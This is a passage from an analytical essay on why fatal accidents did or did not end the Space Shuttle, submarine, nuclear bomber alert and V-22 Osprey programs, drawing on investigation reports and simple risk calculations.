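The Space Force's history lists design deficiencies in the pad among the reasons for ending the work, but according to The Space Review, engineers had fixed or nearly fixed all the major problems by the end of 1985. No shuttle flew from Vandenberg. Demolition crews brought down the old shuttle towers on June 16, 2026, to make way for SpaceX rockets, according to collectSPACE's *Towers for California shuttle launches demolished for SpaceX rockets* (2026).

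The shuttle's pause after Challenger lasted much longer than officials first expected. The April 1986 planning papers assumed a 12-month pause, although one Air Force specialist thought redesigning and testing the booster joint could take two or three years. By July, NASA expected to need until the second quarter of 1988, according to The Press' *Shuttle launch put back* (1986), and a Reagan aide said there was no time pressure. Flights resumed on September 29, 1988, 32 months after the accident.

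The lack of a substitute made it very likely that the shuttle would fly again, but it did not make NASA hurry. After Challenger, the shuttle lost roughly the tasks that rockets could do, as the substitute explanation predicts. But Reagan reassigned those tasks while Titan and Delta were recovering from their own failures, which suggests that a program can lose work to a substitute that officials only expect to have working within a few years.

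### Columbia and the normalization of deviance

Columbia took off on a science mission on January 16, 2003. After 81.9 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and struck the left wing. Some engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but managers judged the strike was no threat and did not get them. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the orbiter reentered the atmosphere. Columbia broke up over Texas, and its crew of seven died.

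The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had reasoned about Columbia's foam in the same way as Challenger's O-rings, although the technical problems were different. The board described this reasoning as the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch decision. It means that people come to accept a departure from the design because it has not yet caused a disaster.

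The shuttle's designers had not expected foam strikes to damage it or its O-rings to erode. When each problem first appeared, engineers analyzed the damage, decided the shuttle could tolerate it, and let the shuttle keep flying. That decision set a precedent. Later incidents of the same kind looked like evidence that the shuttle was behaving as expected, and each safe return strengthened that belief. When a worse incident occurred, engineers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

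Both problems followed this course until shortly before the accidents. In January 1985, after three very cold nights on the pad, hot gas got past a primary O-ring and reached the backup. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return, and research on temperature stayed a low priority. NASA had once listed the joint among its most critical items but later downgraded it. In the month before the Challenger launch, NASA closed the problem in its tracking system.

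The part of the tank that shed the fatal piece of foam had lost foam on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002, a large piece damaged a booster. Managers gave this loss a lower status than earlier losses of the same kind and twice postponed the deadline for corrective action, the second time until after Columbia's flight. They were also trying to launch a section of the space station by February 2004.

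Vaughan, in *System Effects*, stresses that people at NASA were mostly following the rules. They held formal reviews before every flight and stopped flying when they recognized a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct. The reviews did not help with foam or O-rings because senior officials relied on the same engineering groups that had already judged these problems acceptable. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem that everyone knows exists.

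She attributes the second accident to pressures on NASA that stayed much the same after the first, even though the agency changed its procedures. The White House and Congress kept approving ambitious plans and then restricting the money for them. Safety offices still depended on the programs they oversaw for funds. The board wrote that NASA had been a "politicized and vulnerable agency" throughout the shuttle's life. The shuttle's importance protected it from cancellation, but not from the budget cuts and schedules that made another accident more likely.

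Vaughan worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, so her agreement with the board is weaker confirmation than it looks. It still has some value because NASA's own records show the downgrades and missed deadlines. Sally Ride, the only person to serve on both investigations, also noticed what she called "echoes" of Challenger. The two cases also differed, in that booster engineers wrote increasingly worried documents before Challenger, while the board found no similar documents about foam before Columbia.

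### The return to flight and the retirement date

Discovery flew on July 26, 2005, nearly 30 months after the Columbia accident. NASA had removed the foam ramp that caused the damage and added cameras and a long boom for inspecting the orbiter in space. During the launch, another large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank and missed the orbiter. NASA grounded the fleet again until July 2006, so the shuttle flew only once in the 41 months after the accident.

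Before the 2006 flight, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended waiting for another change to the foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to fly. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged, and said that if NASA lost another orbiter, he would look for a way to shut the program down. NASA was again flying with a known foam problem, but this time the objections reached the administrator, and he accepted the risk openly.

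In a January 2004 speech, President Bush set deadlines of 2010 for finishing the space station and retiring the shuttle, 2014 for flying a new crewed spacecraft, and 2020 for returning to the Moon. Most of the initial money would come from moving $11 billion within NASA's five-year budget, with only about $1 billion added. Keeping the shuttle indefinitely would have left little money for the new plans.

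President George W. Bush did not end the shuttle program at once because the shuttle was needed to finish the International Space Station. Russia's Soyuz spacecraft could carry crews and had kept the station occupied since the Columbia accident, but only the shuttle could carry the large station sections waiting on the ground, which were designed for its cargo bay. The United States had also made commitments to its foreign partners. The shuttle was due to retire once the station was complete.

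The Hubble Space Telescope is a smaller test of the same idea. Two days after Bush's speech, Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's administrator, cancelled the last planned repair mission because a crew at Hubble could not reach the space station if their orbiter was damaged. Astronomers and members of Congress protested. NASA considered sending a robot, but a National Academies committee judged a robotic mission unlikely to succeed in time. Griffin restored the shuttle mission in October 2006, and astronauts repaired the telescope in May 2009 while a second shuttle stood ready to rescue them.

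Atlantis made the last shuttle flight in July 2011. The shuttle's replacement was far from ready because the Moon program that included it had fallen behind schedule, and President Barack Obama's administration had moved to cancel that program in 2010. NASA astronauts flew on Russian Soyuz spacecraft until SpaceX carried two of them to the International Space Station in May 2020, almost nine years later.

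### The odds of losing a third orbiter

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but the risk was considerable. Suppose that each flight has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in the loss of the orbiter, and that the flights are independent. The chance that one flight succeeds is 0.99, so the chance that all 22 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 22 times, or about 0.80. That leaves a chance of about 20 percent that at least one fails:

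1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20

The assumption of 1 in 100 is reasonable, since NASA estimated the risk at about 1 in 90 near the end of the program. The record up to and including Columbia was worse, with two losses in 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one orbiter in 22 flights would have been nearly a third.

These figures also mean that the 22 safe flights are weak evidence of how well the repairs worked. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, 22 successes in a row were likely, but even at the older, higher rate the chance was about two in three. Treating the safe flights as proof would repeat the reasoning that made foam strikes seem harmless.

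The same calculation shows how dangerous the original plans were. At the 1985 target of 24 flights a year, a risk of 1 in 100 per flight would have meant about a 21 percent chance of losing an orbiter each year, slightly more than the combined risk of all the flights after Columbia.

### Did Columbia end the shuttle?

Age and cost would have ended the program eventually. The orbiters used technology from the 1970s, needed thousands of workers and had never flown as often or as cheaply as NASA had promised. The accident investigators recommended recertifying the whole vehicle before flying it beyond 2010, which would have been expensive. But the orbiters were not worn out. NASA had designed each for 100 flights, and Discovery, which flew the most, retired after 39.

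NASA's earlier plan is the best evidence that the Columbia accident mattered. In November 2002, three months before the accident, the agency expected to fly the shuttle until at least 2015 and perhaps 2020 or later. The accident probably shortened the program by between four and ten years, which also avoided a great deal of risk. About five flights a year from 2011 to 2020 would have added some 45 flights. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the orbiter, the total chance of losing another after Columbia would have risen from 20 percent to nearly half.

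So the Columbia accident hastened the shuttle's retirement more than it caused it. But its effect is hard to separate from those of age and cost, because it changed what people thought the shuttle cost. Before the accident, officials could easily leave the remaining risk out of the budget. Afterwards, they had to pay for inspections and rescue plans, and imagine explaining a third disaster.

The United States approved a new orbiter in 1986, after Challenger, but set an end date for the shuttle program in 2004, after Columbia. The accidents were alike in death toll and length of pause, and each left NASA with three orbiters, but differences in circumstances help explain the decisions. After Challenger, the United States had a Soviet rival, satellites waiting for the shuttle and no other way to launch a crew. After Columbia, Russia was a partner that could carry American astronauts, and the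 military had its own rockets. Buying another orbiter would also have meant restarting production that had ended years before.

These differences would all have influenced the outcome in the same direction, so the comparison cannot show whether the end of the Cold War or the arrival of substitutes mattered more. The two were also connected, since Soyuz was a substitute only because relations with Russia had improved. The United States kept buying seats even when those relations worsened after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, an arrangement that officials in 1986 probably would not have accepted.

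The Challenger accident probably made the shuttle easier to retire after Columbia. In 1986 the Pentagon needed the shuttle for some of its most important satellites, and its officials joined NASA in asking for a new orbiter. The policy adopted that year moved those satellites to rockets. By 2004 the Pentagon no longer needed the shuttle, and NASA had lost its most powerful ally in keeping it.

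## Accidents in the nuclear forces: Thresher, Palomares and Thule

The Pentagon's turn from the shuttle to rockets had a precedent in its own nuclear forces in the 1960s. The US Navy kept building nuclear submarines after 129 people died aboard the Thresher in 1963, but the US Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock in 1968 after a crash that killed one man. The arrival of other weapons, rather than the number of deaths, explains a good deal of the difference.

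### The loss of the Thresher

The USS Thresher was the first of a new class of attack submarines that were fast, quiet and able to dive much deeper than earlier designs. On April 10, 1963, after nine months in a shipyard, it sank during a test dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod. The Day's *Retired submariner hopes to shine new light on sinking of the Thresher* reports that everyone aboard died: 16 officers, 96 sailors and 17 civilians.

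A naval court of inquiry thought a burst seawater pipe in the engine room was the most likely cause. The Navy's deputy commander for ship design described the probable sequence to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. The shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been bad. At least one probably failed, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt water then shorted electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion.

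As a last resort, the crew tried to make the submarine buoyant by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks to force out water, but this failed too. The court ordered a test of the same system on a sister submarine, the Tinosa, tied up at a pier. Small strainers in the air piping, meant to keep dirt out of the valves, iced over and blocked the flow. Before the accident, the Navy had tested such systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth.

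Bruce Rule, a naval acoustics expert who testified to the court, disagreed about how the trouble began. He had analyzed underwater recordings of the dive and found no sound of high-pressure water hitting the inside of the hull. *55 Years After Thresher Disaster, Navy Still Keeps Secrets on Sub Loss* (2018) reports his view that an electrical failure stopped the reactor's main coolant pumps, which shut the reactor down. The court wrote that the pumps had "slowed or stopped". Rule believed that this vaguer wording deflected blame from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear propulsion program. He also recalled that two officers had tried to make him change his testimony.

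The records that the Navy began releasing in September 2020, after a lawsuit, make an electrical cause more plausible but do not prove it. A volunteer research team explains why in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. During the dive, the Thresher ran its coolant pumps at high speed so it could accelerate quickly in an emergency. At that speed, the pumps depended on generators driven by the reactor's steam, but at low speed they could have run on the battery. If the generators stopped, the pumps would stop and the reactor would shut down automatically. Standard procedure was then to cut off steam to the engines. Rickover testified that the hot reactor could still have made enough steam to bring a submarine to the surface. His office had written a procedure for doing this but had not approved it for general use.

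The team's own, broader explanation is that the Navy had nearly doubled the maximum operating depth of its submarines, from 700 feet to 1,300, without improving specifications, inspections and procedures to match. In a drill before the Thresher sailed, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak. The chief engineer asked for more drills but did not get them.

According to The Independent, the Navy still believes that a burst pipe and electrical problems caused the reactor shutdown. But the court could not determine the cause conclusively, and Defense Media Network reports that no evidence found since has clarified it. Like NASA after Apollo 1, the Navy carried on without knowing what had started the accident. It could do so because the two accounts both end with a submarine that had no power and could not blow its tanks, so fixing the ballast system would help in either case.

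### How SUBSAFE works

While it investigated, the Navy limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In June 1963 it created SUBSAFE, a submarine safety program deliberately limited to keeping the sea out and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. The program's rules cover every structure, system and component critical to those two tasks, all of which fall within a boundary drawn on diagrams.

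Other programs cover reactor safety, weapons and fires. If Rule was right, the fault that sank the Thresher began largely in areas not covered by the program the Navy created after the loss. The Navy addressed that possibility separately by approving the emergency steam procedure and telling crews about the advantages of running pumps at slow speed.

Within the boundary, certification covers design, material, fabrication and testing. The Navy writes the requirements for a pipe fitting, for example, into the purchase contract, and inspectors check the part when it arrives. The shipyard controls how workers store and install it. Workers sign for what they have done, and their signatures, the weld records and the pressure test records stay on file for the life of the submarine. The Navy calls this file "objective quality evidence" and will not certify work that lacks it, no matter who did it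 or how well. Anyone who later disturbs a certified system must document the work and retest the system.

Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, its program manager presents the evidence to a certifying official. Representatives of the engineering authority and the safety office must attend. Both offices are independent of the program manager, and any of the three can stop the process until an objection is resolved. The Navy permits unrestricted operations only after a second review, which follows the trials. Auditors check the records and a sample of the equipment on each submarine, as well as the organizations that do the work, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters.

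The board that investigated the Columbia accident cited SUBSAFE as a model for NASA, but the program had its own lapses. In the mid-1980s, audits and component failures prompted a senior review, which the loss of Challenger made more urgent. The reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up an independent safety and audit office in 1985, and its annual training includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

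Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, when at the old rate it would have lost about 13. Luck can't explain so large a difference. But SUBSAFE can't account for all of it either, because the old rate includes the primitive submarines of the First World War era. Sullivan was also speaking for a program he helped to run.

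The one loss was the USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan noted that the Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certification and said that the program would not have prevented its loss. That is hard to check, since nobody has established why the submarine sank. Five years after the Thresher disaster, the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea because it had chosen to repair the fleet while using it.

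The Navy also kept building submarines. It had authority to build 14 of the Thresher's class and 11 more that were very similar, and it renamed the class after the second boat, the Permit. Hunting Soviet submarines was urgent, and nothing else could do it as quietly as a nuclear submarine. As with Apollo, almost every explanation predicts that the program would survive. The bomber accidents are more informative, because part of the bombers' work did stop.

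### Armed bombers over Spain and Greenland

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground, so it adopted airborne alert. According to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, the United States kept up to 12 nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times in the late 1950s and the 1960s. The flights were so long that the bombers had to refuel several times from tanker aircraft.

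On January 17, 1966, a B-52 bomber collided with its tanker during the flight's third refueling, above the village of Palomares on the coast of Spain. Seven airmen died, and the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell. A hydrogen bomb contains ordinary high explosive, which starts the nuclear reaction by squeezing a core evenly from all sides. If a crash sets off the explosive unevenly, the likely result is a cloud of plutonium, which is most dangerous when inhaled, rather than a nuclear blast. This happened at Palomares, where three of the bombs came down on land.

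The fourth bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the United States did not recover it until April. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* reports that more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup. Some are still waiting for compensation. In December 2026 the United States was considering paying 350 veterans of the operation $150,000 each, according to Actualidad Almanzora's *EE. UU. valora indemnizar con 150.000 dólares a 350 veteranos* (2026).

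Two years after Palomares, on January 21, 1968, a fire broke out aboard a B-52 over Greenland. The pilot tried to reach Thule Air Base, but smoke filled the cabin and the electrical power failed, so he ordered the crew to bail out. Six of the seven survived. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the bomber hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base, and the high explosive in all four of its bombs exploded. Again there was no nuclear explosion, but radioactive debris covered the ice.

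An Air Force team worked day and night through the Arctic winter, scraping up contaminated ice and looking for pieces of the bombs. One uranium component was never found. A BBC story later suggested that a whole bomb had gone missing, but according to Unredacted (2013), a blog about declassified documents, the Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen has convincingly refuted this.

The Palomares and Thule accidents killed no bystanders, but both contaminated territory governed by another country, and the United States lost access as a result. Francisco Franco's government in Spain refused to allow more flights over the country by nuclear-armed aircraft, calling them "out of the question" for the foreseeable future.

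Denmark, which ruled Greenland, was a harder case because its government also had a secret to protect. It publicly banned nuclear weapons from its territory, but a Danish prime minister had secretly acquiesced in American deployments in Greenland, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. Within a day, the foreign minister and the prime minister declared that no aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could fly over Greenland. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule, which hid that armed bombers flew there routinely. Nukestrat calls this a lie that fed rumors for more than 30 years.

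Six days after the crash, the State Department (1968) acknowledged in a secret cable that armed flights had crossed Greenland "from time to time" and said that there were none now. Four months of negotiation followed. The United States promised to remove the contamination, which a Danish official compared to garbage dumped "in someone else's doorway" (National Security Archive, 2025). It also wanted its overflight and storage rights back, but had to accept that each would require consultation with Denmark. A secret agreement still allowed nuclear weapons into Greenland in a defense emergency.

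### Why the flights stopped and the bombers stayed

The Pentagon ended armed airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. By 1968 the United States could do without keeping armed B-52s in the air. It kept the bomber force, however, and for more than two decades afterwards some armed B-52s waited on the ground, ready to take off.

When the flights began, bombers carried most of the country's long-range nuclear weapons, and an attack on their bases might have left it unable to strike back. By 1968 the country also had about a thousand Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 missile submarines, many of them hidden at sea. No surprise attack could have destroyed all of these, so retaliation no longer depended on the bombers. Radar stations in Greenland, Alaska and Britain could give roughly 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and crews on ground alert trained to take off in about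 that time. Early warning therefore provided much of the protection that the flights had given the bombers.

The Thule flights also kept a B-52 circling above the radar station at all hours, so that if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. This task required a plane with a radio, but it did not require hydrogen bombs. The bombs could even have defeated the purpose, because if the bomber had crashed on the base and caused a nuclear explosion, the result would have looked very much like the attack the crew was there to report.

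Still, the missiles and radars were mostly in place before Palomares, and the flights continued. According to Unredacted, senior defense officials had been trying to end them for several years. In December 1965, a month before Palomares, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1965) sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a memorandum about the program. After Palomares, SAC flew fewer of these missions but did not stop them. The opponents won only after a second accident, at Thule, in a country with a veto and an election.

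A substitute seems to have been necessary but not enough to end airborne alert. Missiles made it possible to give up the flights, and the Thule crash determined when that happened, much as the Columbia accident created an opportunity to carry out an existing plan. Unredacted describes how SAC's planners kept a fallback after airborne alert ended by writing a new program for raising the B-52s' alert level in an emergency.

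The two crashes together killed eight airmen, far fewer than died on the Thresher, yet they led to a harsher outcome. This fits the idea that harm to people who never accepted the risk counts for more than the deaths of crews. But the Spanish and Danish governments could close their airspace, a power that angry citizens usually lack. If the plutonium had fallen on an American state in 1968, missiles would have been just as good a substitute for the bomber flights, but no foreign government could have insisted that the flights end.

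### Making the bombs safer

In the earliest nuclear weapons, crews kept the fissile material, which produces the nuclear explosion, apart from the high explosive until they armed the bomb. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the two together so that the weapon was always ready. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1958 that a crash could now scatter plutonium. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a 1959 study by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Sandia accepted that a useful weapon could not be perfectly safe, so safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

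On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One fell by parachute and went through almost the whole arming sequence on the way down. A single switch in the "safe" position prevented it from exploding. The other hit the ground without its parachute, and the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

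A protection called one-point safety was already spreading by then. A weapon is one-point safe if an explosion that starts at any single point in its high explosive produces no nuclear yield. Sandia was discussing the idea in 1959, and it later became a requirement. The accidents at Palomares and Thule in effect tested this protection, because high explosive in the weapons went off but produced no nuclear yield.

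Those accidents also led to a numerical standard. A safety review in the late 1960s set the acceptable risk of an accidental nuclear detonation at one in a million per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, an average of one in ten billion per weapon per year. The standard covered normal handling as well as "abnormal environments", such as crashes and fires. Nobody could confirm such a low risk by observing weapons in service, so engineers had to build bombs whose safety followed from the physics of a few parts.

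The main danger was that stray electricity would reach the detonators after a fire or crash damaged the wiring. Sandia's later designs put the critical circuits behind a barrier. "Strong links" in the barrier pass power only after receiving a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce, while "weak links" fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. Another device completes the circuit only when it senses the conditions of a real launch. The National Security Archive (2022) recounts that Sandia staff called these devices "goofproofers" when presenting them to the military, and that Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. Designers also introduced insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by fire or impact and so reduce the risk of scattering plutonium.

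These improvements went mostly into new weapons, and the old ones stayed in service. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified. William Stevens, a former Sandia official who wrote a history of this work, describes the response as "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's staff began showing officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, which made some of the officials furious. Senior officials reasoned that since no weapon had detonated by accident, they could study the matter further and wait for better designs. NASA's managers reasoned the same way about foam. The Defense Department accepted safety recommendations in principle in 1979, but four of the most worrying weapons were still a concern in the mid-1980s.

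### Secrecy, learning and luck

In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used this history to test two theories. High-reliability theorists hold that a well-designed organization can prevent serious accidents through backup systems, discipline and learning from error. Normal accident theory holds that such accidents are rare but inevitable in hazardous technologies. Sagan examined cases including the Cuban missile crisis and the Thule crash, and sided with normal accident theory. He found that political maneuvering and even cover-ups had limited what the military learned from its close calls. The reaction to the Fowler letter supports this finding, because people who managed the stockpile took a technical warning as an attack on their management.

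The opposing case starts from the fact that no American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Even *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which catalogs the dangers, grants that at least some of the safety systems worked. The switch at Goldsboro did what its designers intended. A system with several safeguards is supposed to stay safe even when a bad crash disables some of them, so an accident in which only the last one held can still count as a success for the design.

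The record itself can't settle this. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, cites a government document that listed at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. Suppose that each serious accident had a 1 in 20 chance of causing a nuclear detonation, and that the accidents were independent. The chance of getting through all 32 without one would be:

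(1 − 0.05)³² ≈ 0.19

So a risk that almost everyone would consider intolerable would still have produced no nuclear detonations about one time in five. The real risk was probably lower, since the weapons were not alike and many had strong protections. But the absence of a nuclear detonation is weak evidence that the safeguards were good enough, and Goldsboro showed that at least one bomb had only one safeguard left. Sagan's argument is the stronger one for the early 1960s. The optimists' case is much stronger for later weapons, which had isolated circuits and insensitive explosives, although the resistance to those designs does not suggest an organization eager to learn.

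Secrecy may have helped the programs survive, and officials feared exposure. The 1959 Sandia study listed, among the dangers of an accidental detonation, public and diplomatic reactions that might lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". In one accident with a Mark 17 hydrogen bomb, the only casualty was a cow, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation reports that the public did not learn of it until the 1980s. Goldsboro came far closer to a nuclear explosion than Thule did, but the public did not know how close, and the armed flights continued for seven more years. Secrecy may not be the only reason they continued, because the country also had far fewer missiles to fall back on in 1961.

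Congress kept funding submarines after the loss of the Thresher, even though it had heard a great deal about what went wrong. The Navy testified about the loss to Congress's atomic energy committee within three months and again the following year. By contrast, the public had seen only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony from the court of inquiry when researchers sued for its records in 2019, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

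Exposure did change the treatment of one nuclear weapon, the short-range attack missile carried by B-52s on ground alert. Pentagon and Energy Department officials had avoided questions about the safety of its warhead for years. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified, and the Washington Post published the story. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime. The bombers stayed on alert with other weapons, so secrecy had protected this dangerous missile much more than the arsenal it belonged to.

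## The V-22 Osprey's record of repeated fatal crashes

Nuclear bombers' armed alert flights ended only after a second crash, so accidents may add up politically even when no single one is enough to force a change. The V-22 Osprey's much longer accident record offers a test of this. The program continued after every crash, though the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counts 65 deaths in Osprey accidents up to July 2025, 30 of them before the aircraft entered service in 2007.

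### The aircraft Cheney tried to cancel

Each end of the Osprey's wing carries a nacelle, a housing that contains an engine and the gearbox for a large rotor. The nacelles point upward for takeoff, so the rotors lift the aircraft like a helicopter's. In flight, the pilot tilts the nacelles forward and the rotors act as propellers. A shaft through the wing connects the two sides, so one engine can turn both rotors if the other fails. If that connection also fails, one side keeps lifting while the other drops, and the aircraft rolls over.

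The Marine Corps wanted the Osprey to replace its aging CH-46 helicopters. According to *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (Bolkcom, 2002), the Osprey could carry 24 equipped troops about 200 nautical miles at 250 knots, which the CH-46 could not do. Marine planners intended to land troops from ships far beyond the horizon and saw no substitute for the Osprey in that role.

In April 1989, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney removed the Osprey from the budget to save money, telling a House committee that helicopters could perform its "very narrow mission". The Marine Corps defined that mission differently. Helicopters could carry Marines ashore, but not at the speed and distance its plans called for.

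Congress took the Marines' side. In June 1989 a House subcommittee voted 11 to 7 to restore funding for the Osprey by cutting research money for the B-2 stealth bomber, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs Cuts in Stealth Research*. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, led the effort. *Cheap Shots* (2005) points out that a Boeing plant in his district stood to gain work. Cheney then refused to spend the money Congress had approved. In 1992 GAO advised that he had no authority to withhold it, and the Pentagon gave in that summer.

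Tracy (1992), in *The V-22 Controversy*, describes the coalition that saved the Osprey from cancellation. The Bell-Boeing partnership that made the aircraft had dozens of subcontractors in 47 states. Supporters in Congress ranged from the liberal Ron Dellums to the conservative Robert Dornan. The head of the Marine Corps formally backed the president's budget, but whenever a committee asked his opinion, he said that only the Osprey would do. Tracy thinks the program would probably have died as a "pork" project without the Corps' support. He was a Marine officer and hardly neutral, but his point is plausible, because contracts gave legislators a reason to want the aircraft and the Marines gave them a military argument for it.

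The Osprey remained hard to cancel even though the Cold War was ending during these years, which counts against security framing as the main explanation. The lack of a substitute is no better an explanation unless one accepts the Marines' definition of the aircraft's job over the defense secretary's.

### The crashes of 1992 and 2000

Nobody had yet died in an Osprey when Cheney objected to the program's cost. A prototype crashed in June 1991 because of faulty wiring, but nobody was killed. On July 20, 1992, just as the Pentagon was relenting, another prototype caught fire while landing at Quantico, Virginia, and all seven people aboard died. Investigators blamed failed components and design problems in the nacelles. Congress then fully funded the program for the next year. Tracy, writing five months later, explains the funding without mentioning the fatal crash.

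The crashes of 2000 came at a riskier time for the program, because the Pentagon was due to decide that December whether to begin full production. On April 8, 19 Marines died near Tucson, Arizona, while practicing an evacuation. Their pilot was descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute, above the recommended limit of 800. A rotor that sinks too fast at low forward speed drops into its own turbulent downwash and loses lift, a condition called vortex ring state. Marine investigators blamed human factors and noted that helicopters face the same danger. Test flights resumed after two months.

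In November the Pentagon's director of testing reported that the Osprey was not "operationally suitable", mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. On December 11 another Osprey crashed in North Carolina and killed four Marines, including the program's most experienced pilot. A hydraulic line had burst, and a software fault made the aircraft speed up and slow down violently as the pilots tried to recover.

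That month, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a mechanic sent the news media a letter alleging that a squadron commander had ordered his staff to lie about the aircraft's condition until the production decision. The commander soon admitted falsifying maintenance records, and the Marine Corps removed him. The approaching decision gave the squadron a motive to hide the need for repairs, even though it was also a chance for officials to demand them.

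If accumulated accidents led to cancellation, the Osprey would have been canceled in early 2001. Its crashes had killed 23 Marines in a year, its maintenance records were unreliable, and Cheney had just become vice president. That April, a four-member panel chaired by a retired Marine general concluded that the aircraft was not ready for use but that its design was not inherently flawed. The panel recommended continuing the program and cutting production to the "bare minimum" while engineers fixed a long list of faults.

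The Pentagon requested 12 aircraft for the following year, less than half the number it had once planned. Officials said this would keep the subcontractors in business during the redesign. Edward Aldridge, who had fought NASA over the shuttle in the 1980s, was now in charge of buying weapons for the Pentagon. He took the production decision away from the Navy and expected at least two more years of flight tests.

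Flights resumed 17 months after the December crash. Engineers had redesigned the hydraulics and software, and later tests showed that pilots could escape vortex ring state by tilting the rotors forward about 15 degrees. The Pentagon approved full production in 2005, and the Osprey entered service two years later.

### Twenty deaths in 2022 and 2023

Four more Ospreys crashed between March 2022 and November 2023. Investigators attributed the crashes in Norway and Australia to pilot error. The other two began with mechanical faults that engineers had known about for years.

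On June 8, 2022, five Marines died when their Osprey crashed in California after a hard clutch engagement. A clutch connects each engine to its gearbox. As it wears, it can slip and then grab again, sending a sudden surge of power through the drive system. Both clutches did this at once, and the pilots could not have recovered. Engineers still did not know exactly why clutches slipped, but the slips had occurred in clutch assemblies with more than 800 flight hours, and both assemblies in this aircraft had more than 2,000.

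On November 29, 2023, eight airmen died when their Osprey crashed off Yakushima, Japan. Sensors had warned the crew several times of metal chips in the gearbox oil, and the pilot disregarded some of the warnings. Then a gear fractured and the left gearbox failed. The aviation news service The Air Current reports that the likely cause was an inclusion, an impurity that leaves a weak point in the steel.

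Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the Osprey for all the services, grounded the fleet that December. It allowed flights again in March 2024 but required Ospreys to stay within 30 minutes of a place to land. In November 2024 another gear broke because of an inclusion, an impurity in the metal. That crew landed safely, and NAVAIR briefly halted flights again. The 30-minute limit still applied to the Navy and Air Force in September 2025.

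Congress held a hearing and complained that the Pentagon was slow to hand over its accident reports. For fiscal 2025, it authorized $60 million more than the Pentagon had requested for Osprey safety improvements, but appropriated slightly less for the program than requested.

### How dangerous is the Osprey?

GAO and NAVAIR published separate reviews of the Osprey on the same day in December 2025. GAO used the Defense Department's accident data and interviews at seven Osprey units, which it did not present as a representative sample. It calculated the combined rate of Class A and Class B accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Class A accidents involve a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2 million in damage. Class B accidents involve less severe injuries or damage between $600,000 and $2 million.

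The Marine Corps and Air Force had 18 serious Osprey accidents in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Their accident rates were between 36 and 88 percent higher than each service's average for the previous eight years.

In *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, the defense analyst Robbin Laird (2025) objects to the method, arguing that combining the classes treats pilot errors, maintenance mistakes and broken parts as a single property of the aircraft. He prefers the ten-year Class A rate, which puts the Marine version slightly below the average for all Marine aircraft. He also says that accidents have risen across several fleets because crews fly too little and mechanics lack parts. The table compares the two measures, using figures from GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

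| Measure, by fiscal year | Marine Corps Osprey | Air Force Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| Class A and B accidents per 100,000 hours, 2015–2022 | 8.58 | 50.58 |
| Class A and B accidents per 100,000 hours, 2023–2024 | 13.93 | 88.74 |
| Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, 2015–2024 | 2.56 | 11.55 |
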